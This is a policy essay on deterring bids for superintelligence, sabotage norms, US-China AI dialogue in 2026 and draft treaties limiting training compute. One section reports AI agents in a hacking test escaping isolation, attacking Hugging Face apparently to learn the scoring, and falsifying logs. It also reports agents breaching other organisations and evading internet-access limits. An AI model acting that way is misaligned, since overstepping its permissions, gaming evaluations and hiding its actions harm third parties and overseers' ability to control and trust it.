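A state can stop a bid only if it notices the bid in time. Spies can count chips and data centres, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that these are unreliable guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less infrastructure than the leading American ones. A government could miss a real bid in this way, or it could see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack a harmless project. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived.

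Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. The original proposal also held that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this argument circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to respond to something it could see only if its rival had already let inspectors in.

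Critics also doubt that anyone could tell when a bid had begun. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country could approach superintelligence gradually, without taking any single step that would justify an attack. MIRI adds that the line could be drawn no later than about the point when research is fully automated, because progress might then be too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between recursion and superintelligence, and that deterrence does not need an exact line. The United States, for example, has never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke nuclear retaliation, yet no cyberattack has taken down its power grid.

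The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because everyone notices a blackout, while two governments watching the same laboratory could disagree in good faith about whether people still directed its research.

The gravest objection is that sabotage could lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore rather risk American superintelligence than try to sabotage it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would rest solely on threats of ballistic attack. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. In the same essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*,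 written for the research organisation RAND, he also expects each side to watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics blame MAIM for tensions that superintelligence itself creates, and that graduated measures would reduce those tensions. This is a fair answer if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but it is less convincing against Mazarr, who proposes instead that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress.

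### What a norm against sabotage does to the value of a bid

An invented example shows the conflict. Suppose a successful bid is worth 100 to the state that makes it, the chance of success is 50 percent, and failure costs 20. Holding back is worth 0. If nobody interferes, the bid is worth

*0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40*

and a calculating government makes it. Now suppose rivals have an 80 percent chance of disabling the project. It survives one time in five and then succeeds half the time, so its chance of success is 10 percent. The bid is worth

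*0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8*

and the government does better to hold back. With these numbers, sabotage deters the bid only if its chance of working is above two-thirds. If both states adopt a norm against sabotage and keep it, the bid is worth 40 again.

The deterrent is also fragile, as small changes to the example show:

| Situation | Value of bidding | Value of holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
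| No sabotage | 40 | 0 | Bid |
| 80 percent chance of being disabled | −8 | 0 | Hold back |
| The same, but success is worth 200 | 2 | 0 | Bid |
| The same, but failure costs nothing extra | 10 | 0 | Bid |
| The same, but a rival may win if this state holds back | −8 | −30 | Bid |

MIRI worries about the case where success is worth 200. It thinks sabotage would usually delay a project rather than end it, and that a delay is a small deterrent when the prize may be world dominance. The row in which failure brings no extra loss resembles an objection by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a state that halts its programme loses essentially what a successful attack would take from it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to divert resources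 to protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions.

In the last row, fear of the rival makes deterrence fail, so the threat has to restrain both states at once. That fear may be misplaced, since Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They want the United States to avoid provoking a race.

A norm against sabotage is safer if something else limits superintelligence bids. The threat of a penalty afterwards is unlikely to be enough. If other states had an 80 percent chance of detecting an unhindered bid, they would have to impose a penalty of more than 50, whether or not the bid succeeded, to make it not worth attempting. But a state that had won a decisive advantage could ignore them. The limit therefore has to take effect before a bid succeeds, for example through caps, verified by inspection, on the computing power that any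 project may use.

Mazarr avoids much of the conflict because he doubts that any single leap would let one country dominate. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, though he concedes that a single profound threshold could change this. In the example, even an unhindered bid stops being worthwhile if success is worth no more than 20, so his pledge would be most reliable where bids are least tempting. He would combine the pledge with continued investment in AI, close intelligence on rivals and better protection against attack. That protection would undermine MAIM, which needs projects to stay vulnerable.

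A compromise would forbid sabotage except against a bid for superintelligence. Each government would then judge for itself what counted as a bid, much as states have stretched the right of self-defence. Because a ban on sabotage protects whoever is ahead and a ban on bids protects whoever is behind, rivals may find it easier to accept both than either alone. The norms can also support each other, since a state confident that nobody is making a bid has little reason to sabotage anyone.

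The India-Pakistan agreement on nuclear installations is a cautionary parallel, since the two countries made it when they already had less to gain from a strike than before.

### How states have reacted to attacks on weapons programmes

States have sabotaged and bombed rivals' weapons programmes, and other governments' reactions have varied. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter but imposed no sanctions. Few governments protested when Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. Israel did not admit the raid until 2018, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor.

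Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. MIRI says that it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected, and takes this as a sign that sabotage delays a programme rather than stopping it. Most governments made no public comment, but because the attack was secret, their silence is weak evidence that they approved.

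In June 2025 Israel openly attacked Iran's nuclear sites. The leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself and said that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. The United States joined the attacks nine days after they began and justified its part to the Security Council as collective self-defence. Russia and China condemned the attacks, but the Council adopted no condemnation.

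These reactions suggest a weak norm against attacking weapons programmes, which governments readily set aside when they fear the programme more than the attack. The reactions are an imperfect guide to AI. Iran had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and the day before Israel attacked, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found it in breach of its obligations to inspectors. No state has made a comparable promise about superintelligence, so a saboteur could not claim to be enforcing one.

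Iraq, Syria and Iran were also much weaker than the states that attacked them. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and sounded out the Soviet Union about it, but President Johnson decided against an attack, and China built its bomb. A great power may let a rival's dangerous project succeed rather than risk war. Sabotage can also make later detection harder, as when Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors within weeks of the 2025 strikes.

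### From threats to a norm

Even if MAIM kept both powers from bidding for superintelligence for ten years, their restraint might be only an equilibrium, which would end once one of them could fully protect its project from sabotage. If a norm had formed by then, that government's own officials and allies would demand that it justify a bid.

Threats of sabotage could give a norm against superintelligence bids time to grow. Governments might explain their restraint, for instance by saying that no state should hold such power alone, and a later leader who wanted to make a bid would have to argue against that. Countries outside the rivalry could also criticise a bid. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be alarmed by a recursion, because a loss of control would endanger them too. Laboratories and ministries might write the limit into their reviews and training until staff took it for granted.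 Inspections could then gradually replace the threat of sabotage as the safeguard.

This would require the standoff to last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that a regime of sabotage threats stays stable only while states can monitor and disrupt each other's projects. It leaves open what might turn such a regime into a verified agreement, but mentions credible promises of non-aggression and sharing the benefits of AI as possibilities.

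The norms could also form in the wrong order. Hendrycks and Khoja predict that states will come to regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation and to accept efforts to disrupt it. Wildeford and Delaney describe the existing attitude as nearly the reverse, with training AI seen as normal and legitimate and firing missiles at data centres seen as unacceptable. If that attitude becomes a norm first, the rivals will have a norm against sabotage but nothing yet to replace sabotage as a deterrent to superintelligence bids.

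## How far norms of AI forbearance have come

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China appeared to have publicly promised to leave the other's AI projects alone or to refrain from a bid for superintelligence. Their leaders had discussed AI at three summits that year, and campaigners had been asking governments for limits since 2025, but talks and petitions do not prove that a norm exists. As with land mines and nuclear weapons, the evidence would be governments calling such acts wrong, making excuses when they commit them, or condemning others who do.

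### Campaigners and their opponents

The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared in September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. More than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Their examples included an AI launching nuclear weapons, or copying or improving itself without human permission, but they left the final choice to governments. A few weeks before that deadline, governments were not close to an agreement.

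A month later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

Each appeal lacked one of the elements Jurkovich requires of a norm. The Red Lines appeal addressed governments but did not specify which acts to forbid. The superintelligence statement specified an act to ban but did not make clear who had to enforce the ban.

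The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay with a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. The emphasis had moved from banning superintelligence to controlling how fast companies approach it. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Amodei thought regulation would require cooperation with China, but also that China should be actively prevented from becoming the dominant AI power. A Chinese official could reasonably take this as a request for China to slow down while it is behind.

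President Trump called fears that AI threatens humanity a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China win the AI race, and Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Opponents of global labour standards had used the same tactic when they called the standards protectionism.

The two governments' objections differed. Trump has long argued that regulation would hold back American innovation. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, insisting that talks with China must not "drift toward global governance". China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China therefore accepts international rules in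 principle, though it has not proposed a rule against trying to be first.

None of the four appeals was mainly about sabotage. No comparable campaign seems to have adopted Mazarr's proposed pledge against preemption.

### The attack on Hugging Face as a focal crisis

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks with little supervision. It had meant to isolate the agents, but they broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. The agents also falsified logs to hide what they were doing, according to a Reuters report relayed by the American broadcaster VOA.

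Other cases soon became public. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal, and OpenAI admitted that its agents had probed American government websites. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

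These incidents drew attention to loss of control, meaning AI systems that do things their makers neither ordered nor foresaw, rather than to a rival's bid for superintelligence. The agents belonged to private American companies, and those that attacked Hugging Face did so during a company's test, not on a government's orders. Someone alarmed by the attack might want every laboratory to be more careful and still want their own country to be first. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took much the same position in November, arguing in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

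The incidents are more relevant to sabotage. If an agent broke into a foreign data centre by accident, the victim might think a government had sent it. A paper from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that such incidents "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation". Two states that wanted to refrain from sabotage would need a way to tell an accident from an attack.

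When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). This was two months before the attack, so the incidents cannot explain why the two governments began to talk. Both countries were worried about misuse of AI at the time, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. On 21 July, a day after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks, which Reuters had learned of from several sources.

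The incidents could more plausibly have influenced what the governments discussed. Stan reports that American officials proposed an alert system for dangerous AI incidents at talks just before the September summit. Similarly, a crisis helped bring about the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow but did less for the test ban. An alert system was also the easiest remedy to accept, because neither side had to give up any AI research. Amodei's slower pace and the campaigners' ban would have required far greater sacrifices, and neither government adopted them.

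### The dialogue and the incident channel

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments described the outcome in almost the same words. Each announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due in or by November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it.

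The American name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean any kind of AI. A dialogue about its risks need not cover systems far beyond human ability, let alone a state's attempt to build one first. Bessent has suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. The two powers share both dangers, but each would see an attempt by the other to build such a system first as a threat.

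The two governments did not announce any promise of restraint. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that they also left open what counts as an incident and what each side would have to report. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an alert might follow if an agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. In mid-November, the two governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China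 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing arrangement modelled partly on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. They argue that such talks last if they are regular, keep to a narrow subject and are useful to both sides. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that this channel did not survive the change of president in Washington.

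The incident channel could still help a norm against sabotage form. Suppose an American agent damages a Chinese computing centre and Washington uses the channel to explain that nobody ordered it. That would be some evidence of a norm, though Washington might offer the same explanation only because it feared retaliation.

### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

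VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained which operations are "major" or how anyone would verify compliance. The understanding goes further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It resembles the spoken promise between India and Pakistan in 1985, but it is vaguer and its details come from one side.

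At a press conference on 20 November, Trump went further and announced that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that two months earlier he had wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". The change is notable, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two sides would negotiate them. He was also under pressure at home over a series of technology outages. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes him as saying at the same press conference, "Whoever wins SI wins".

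It is less clear whether the dialogue held its own session in November. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's commerce ministry counted the September talks between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as the first session and promised another before the end of November. Bessent expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue and the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). KJZZ's and VOA's reports on the results of the trip mention neither a separate session nor such an exchange.

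The leaders could put a norm in writing when they wanted to. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that repeated the nuclear powers' 2022 statement against nuclear war. That wording already existed, whereas an AI text would have needed new wording, but the leaders still chose to leave the understanding on military AI unwritten.

The understanding on human control would not stop a state from racing to build superintelligence or sabotaging a rival's data centre, because the state could keep a person in charge of every weapon during the race and have a person order the sabotage.

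### Company pauses and the White House accord

AI companies held back in 2026, mainly because they did not trust their own systems. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. In September another agent got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and halted much of their other use, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had shelved the release of the next version. Anthropic paused some riskier training and outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

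These pauses were not forbearance between rival states. OpenAI paused because its agents kept escaping, and it promised to resume once it was confident in new safeguards, whatever Chinese companies did. A long pause might slow an American bid, but it would not show that the American government considered a bid wrong.

Competition also limits how long companies will wait. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In Granovetter's terms, it raised its threshold. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators, but admitting evaluators is easier than slowing development.

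The White House accord of 29 September did not require them to slow down either. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It assumes that companies will keep building advanced AI and asks them to manage the risks through internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Days earlier he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and in Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist regulation" that would "control or stifle" the technology.

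### The stage each norm has reached

The entries in this table are judgements on the public record, which would not show what officials say in private.

| Evidence | Norm against sabotage | Norm against superintelligence bids |
|---|---|---|
| Norm entrepreneurs | A few researchers | Public campaigns since 2025, with some support in the US Congress |
| Either government calls the act wrong | Not specifically | No, and both have attacked calls for limits |
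| Excuses for departing from restraint | None known | None known |
| Condemnation of another state for the act | None known | None known |
| Stage | Before emergence | Early emergence |

Norm entrepreneurs are promoting a norm against bids for superintelligence, and they are slowly gaining allies. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who helped to write the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari reposted it and called on Congress to "ban artificial superintelligence". But the norm has no sponsor in either of the two governments that could make such a bid.

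Officials in Washington felt they had to excuse cooperation. Bessent assured his audience that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and Kratsios promised that the dialogue would not lead to global governance. Neither apologised for trying to stay ahead. Their remarks suggest that, among the people they wanted to reassure, the norm is that a country should try to win. Chinese officials are harder to read, because they talk about human control and cooperation and say little in public about what China would do with a decisive lead.

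No one can yet tell whether there is a tacit norm against sabotage. Neither government appears to have publicly accused the other of sabotaging an AI project, but fear of retaliation, or sabotage that stayed secret, could explain this as easily as a shared standard. Campaigners could at least base a norm against sabotage on the UN experts' 2015 norm protecting critical infrastructure, if governments declared their largest data centres part of that infrastructure.

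China's complaints about chip controls support the same conclusion. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new American rule further restricting Chinese access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to the rule. A government that resents export controls would presumably resent physical damage to its data centres more. If such complaints become a shared standard, it will protect AI projects from interference without limiting what they may aim for.

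Some evidence would change these judgements. A norm against bids for a decisive lead would be well into its emergence if either government said it would not seek one and gave a reason other than fear of the other side. It would also be evidence of a norm if a government stopped one of its own companies from fully automating AI research, or if officials accused of making a bid began to deny it instead of boasting that they were ahead. For sabotage, the best evidence would come from the first exposed attack. If the attacker's allies criticised the attack, or the attacker claimed it was an accident, a norm would probably have begun to form. If the victim simply struck back and other governments said nothing, the earlier restraint was more likely prudence than a norm.

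Trump and Xi were expected to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If they write down the "joint guardrails" there, whether the text restricts what the two states may build will matter more than how warm it is. A promise to keep AI under human control would advance neither norm. But even a vague statement that neither country should seek to dominate the other through AI would be the first declared step against a bid for dominance.

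## Whether AI forbearance could be codified

Governments have mostly put unwritten restraint into treaties when neither side had much to gain by breaking the agreement and the text required little beyond what they were already doing. A promise not to sabotage a rival's AI projects might meet both conditions as long as neither side thinks the other is about to win, but a promise not to try to build superintelligence meets neither condition today.

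### The five conditions applied

The entries below are judgements, and new technology could change several of them.

| Condition | Not sabotaging AI projects | Not making a superintelligence bid |
|---|---|---|
| The act can be defined | Partly | Only through a substitute, such as computing power |
| Breaches can be detected | Open attacks yes, covert ones poorly | Large data centres mostly, new methods poorly |
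| No early gain from defecting | Only while neither side is close to a decisive lead | No |
| Need to bind successors or third parties | Some | Strong |
| Text costs little beyond practice | Probably | No |

Covert sabotage is hard to define and to notice, unlike a missile strike on a data centre. If an intruder corrupted a little of a rival's training data, the rival's engineers might mistake the damage for a bug. A promise not to sabotage rivals would also become more tempting to break over time. A state that thought its rival was a month from a decisive lead would gain more from sabotage than ever before, so the promise would be weakest when the leader most relied on it.

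A bid depends partly on intention, so a treaty would have to ban something that inspectors can measure. It would also stop work that companies are already doing, and it would need more signatories than the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that another country would catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China paused.

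### Satellites, reactors and bombs in orbit

The satellite clause of 1972 is a good model for protecting the means of monitoring AI, but a poor one for protecting AI projects. Each superpower tolerated the other's satellites because it wanted its own to survive. A state that damages a rival's data centre slows the rival down and can still monitor it. Satellites also reveal less about AI than about missile silos. They can find a large data centre and its power lines, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one.

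Two AI powers could exchange lists of data centres, as India and Pakistan do with nuclear installations. But an attack on a reactor could spread fallout over a wide area, whereas Scher and colleagues think a data centre could probably be shut down with little harm to people nearby. An attacker would therefore have one less reason to hold back. An annual list would also go out of date quickly. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, according to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

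The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is the closest parallel to a ban on attempts to build superintelligence, because governments agreed to it before anyone had put such a weapon there. They could accept weak verification because bombs in orbit offered little that missiles did not. Weak verification would be riskier for superintelligence, since a state that built one secretly might gain an advantage that nobody could reverse. Verification would also be harder, because AI companies would use the same chips and staff for an attempt that they use for commercial products, whereas no company put bombs in orbit as part of its ordinary business.

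### The 2025 draft agreement

The most detailed proposal is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. Its first article forbids governments to develop superintelligence or let anyone under their jurisdiction do so. It defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft lets other governments assume that a developer is trying to build superintelligence if it exceeds the limits on training without permission.

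The draft sets its limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times that amount, so the limit is below what companies were already using in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs are unrestricted. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models.

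Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, while 16 would need two years. The draft therefore requires owners to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and would update their lists of them at least every 90 days. They would also promise, in words borrowed from the ABM Treaty, not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of monitoring.

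The draft restricts research as well, because a better method can do the same job with fewer chips. Officials would interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Other countries could join, and those that stayed out could not normally buy AI chips from members. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members need not themselves enforce the ban on outsiders but must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by others.

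Those measures include sabotage. If a member has credible evidence that anyone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits, it may take "Protective Actions" such as cyberattacks or military strikes, normally only after trying sanctions. Other members promise not to retaliate against measured actions. The draft codifies the compromise that forbids bids for superintelligence and permits sabotage to stop them. It contains no general promise to leave AI projects alone, so a state's data centres would be protected only if it kept within the limits.

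### Objections and replies

A government might object that the agreement would lead to the attacks it is supposed to control. Each member judges for itself whether the evidence is credible, and under the presumption about intent, a company that slightly exceeded the training limit could expose its country to sabotage. Scher and colleagues reply that states already claim a right to act in self-defence, and that stating the conditions openly makes deterrence clearer and abuse easier to spot. The Executive Council would review each action and could reprimand a state that went too far, but only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

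The same rule weakens the inspections. Members may request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, and the host must open it within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has agreed. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. A refusal would arouse suspicion, and both countries could still use their own spies and satellites. But if inspections are meant to replace threats of sabotage, the two strongest members should not be able to veto inspections of themselves.

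Critics also fear that governments could use chip registers and the tracking of researchers to control their own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but argue that unrestricted development is worse, because a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a good reason to limit AI, though some governments could still abuse the powers needed to do it.

Others think the agreement is too permissive, because a country that kept its chips could break out before anyone stopped it. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a breakout might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues rely on inspection instead, because they want people to keep using existing AI systems.

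The political objection is the strongest. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet want such an agreement, and MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* admits that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law". They want a text to be ready if leaders change their minds. That is reasonable, since the 1963 test ban talks returned to an exemption that negotiators had drafted earlier.

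### Rival plans and research on verification

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on training above a set amount of computing power. The main alternative in 2026 is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presented in its scenario *AI 2040*. The group's announcement describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips, and companies train models only in audited data centres.

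Plan A lets AI advance much further before stopping than the MIRI draft does. It also opens research to the other side, whereas MIRI would ban much of it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that openness could help people identify dangerous developments and stop them. But a rival can copy what it is allowed to see, so the leader would probably lose its lead sooner. Semafor reports that people who want faster AI development have criticised the plan and dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

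Researchers have meanwhile studied how to check such promises. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to track and control AI chips only by technical feasibility. It leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are usually why governments refuse inspections, and it does not cover consumer graphics cards. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores the harder task of checking what researchers are working on, and warns that evaders could use such studies as a guide.

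### Rules that have to keep up with AI

Rival powers took between three and twelve years to turn restraint into the treaties on satellites, orbital weapons and nuclear installations. AI could change a great deal in that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, developers would need 1/27 as much after three years and about 1/530,000 as much after twelve.

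A fixed limit would soon stop working at that rate. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leaves those below 10²² unmonitored, a hundredfold difference. If methods became three times as efficient each year, they would close that gap in a little over four years. A developer could then match today's forbidden models without telling anyone. A single invention can also speed up progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved as much computing power as about two years of ordinary progress.

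The ban on research is supposed to prevent this. The draft also sets up a technical body whose head can change the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. A technical body therefore avoids the delay of negotiation but doesn't resolve disagreement. If a new method helped China more than the United States, China could block approval and let the change lapse.

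The draft may already be out of date in one respect. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much just by being run, which made inspection easier. Rendall and colleagues suspect that coding agents have begun to change that. If so, inspectors would also have to check what existing models are doing, which is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one.

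A pause can also become less stable even if nobody invents anything. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a country that trails the leader and advances partly by copying. Its progress each month is

*own research + δ × gap*

where *gap* is the leader's advantage and *δ* is the share of it that the follower closes each month by copying. The follower has less to copy as it gets closer. In Gan's example, it starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from copying, so it needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped.

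If both countries stop but keep buying chips, so that computing power doubles every six months, either could cheat faster as the pause went on. After two years, a cheating follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up, which leaves the leader less time to find out and respond. More monitoring can make up for this, but after 18.9 months in this example, it costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

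Gan's numbers come from an invented scenario and depend on assumptions about what each country values, so the nineteenth month is not a reliable date to plan around. The direction of the result is more reliable, and it raises a concern about Plan A's sixty-month pause. The MIRI draft partly addresses this concern by letting the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

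Limits can also outlast the danger they were meant for. Finke surveyed the main treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval arms and the environment, and found that none states a specific condition for ending the treaty altogether. Finke recommends a pause of fixed length, after which an organisation founded at its start would specify the conditions for developing AI safely. A simple expiry date would be easier to verify, but companies might spend the pause preparing to race when it ended.

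The plans also differ on withdrawal. Finke suggests four months' notice, so that members could respond if an outsider began building a large data centre. The MIRI draft requires twelve months and makes the departing state give up its large chip clusters. That protects everyone else, but a government that wanted to leave because it feared an outsider would hardly give up its clusters first. It might secretly break the agreement instead, or refuse to join.

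### The case against a treaty

A government that wanted to cheat would have several ways to avoid detection. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They think intelligence services could find data centres of 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about those of 1,000. Military data centres would probably get lighter inspection, and a few researchers might find a new method without using many chips. Each government would have to assume that its rival had considered these options.

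Private companies own most of the chips and employ most of the researchers. One of them could automate its research for profit and pass the limit before its government had decided anything. To prevent this, the United States would need laws that Congress has not passed, and might have to compensate the owners of any chips it took over. In 2026 the government had only a voluntary accord with the companies.

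Above all, a state that expects to win has little reason to stop. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both governments expect to win, each will see a treaty as a trick to deny it victory. Even in Gan's model, where both would gain from a mutual pause, racing remains stable because neither gains by stopping alone.

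### The case for a treaty

Few states have to agree at the start. The United States and China lead in AI by a wide margin, and an agreement between two powers is easier to negotiate and monitor than one among dozens of states, such as a cyber treaty. Together they could offer other countries chips and security to join, or threaten sanctions.

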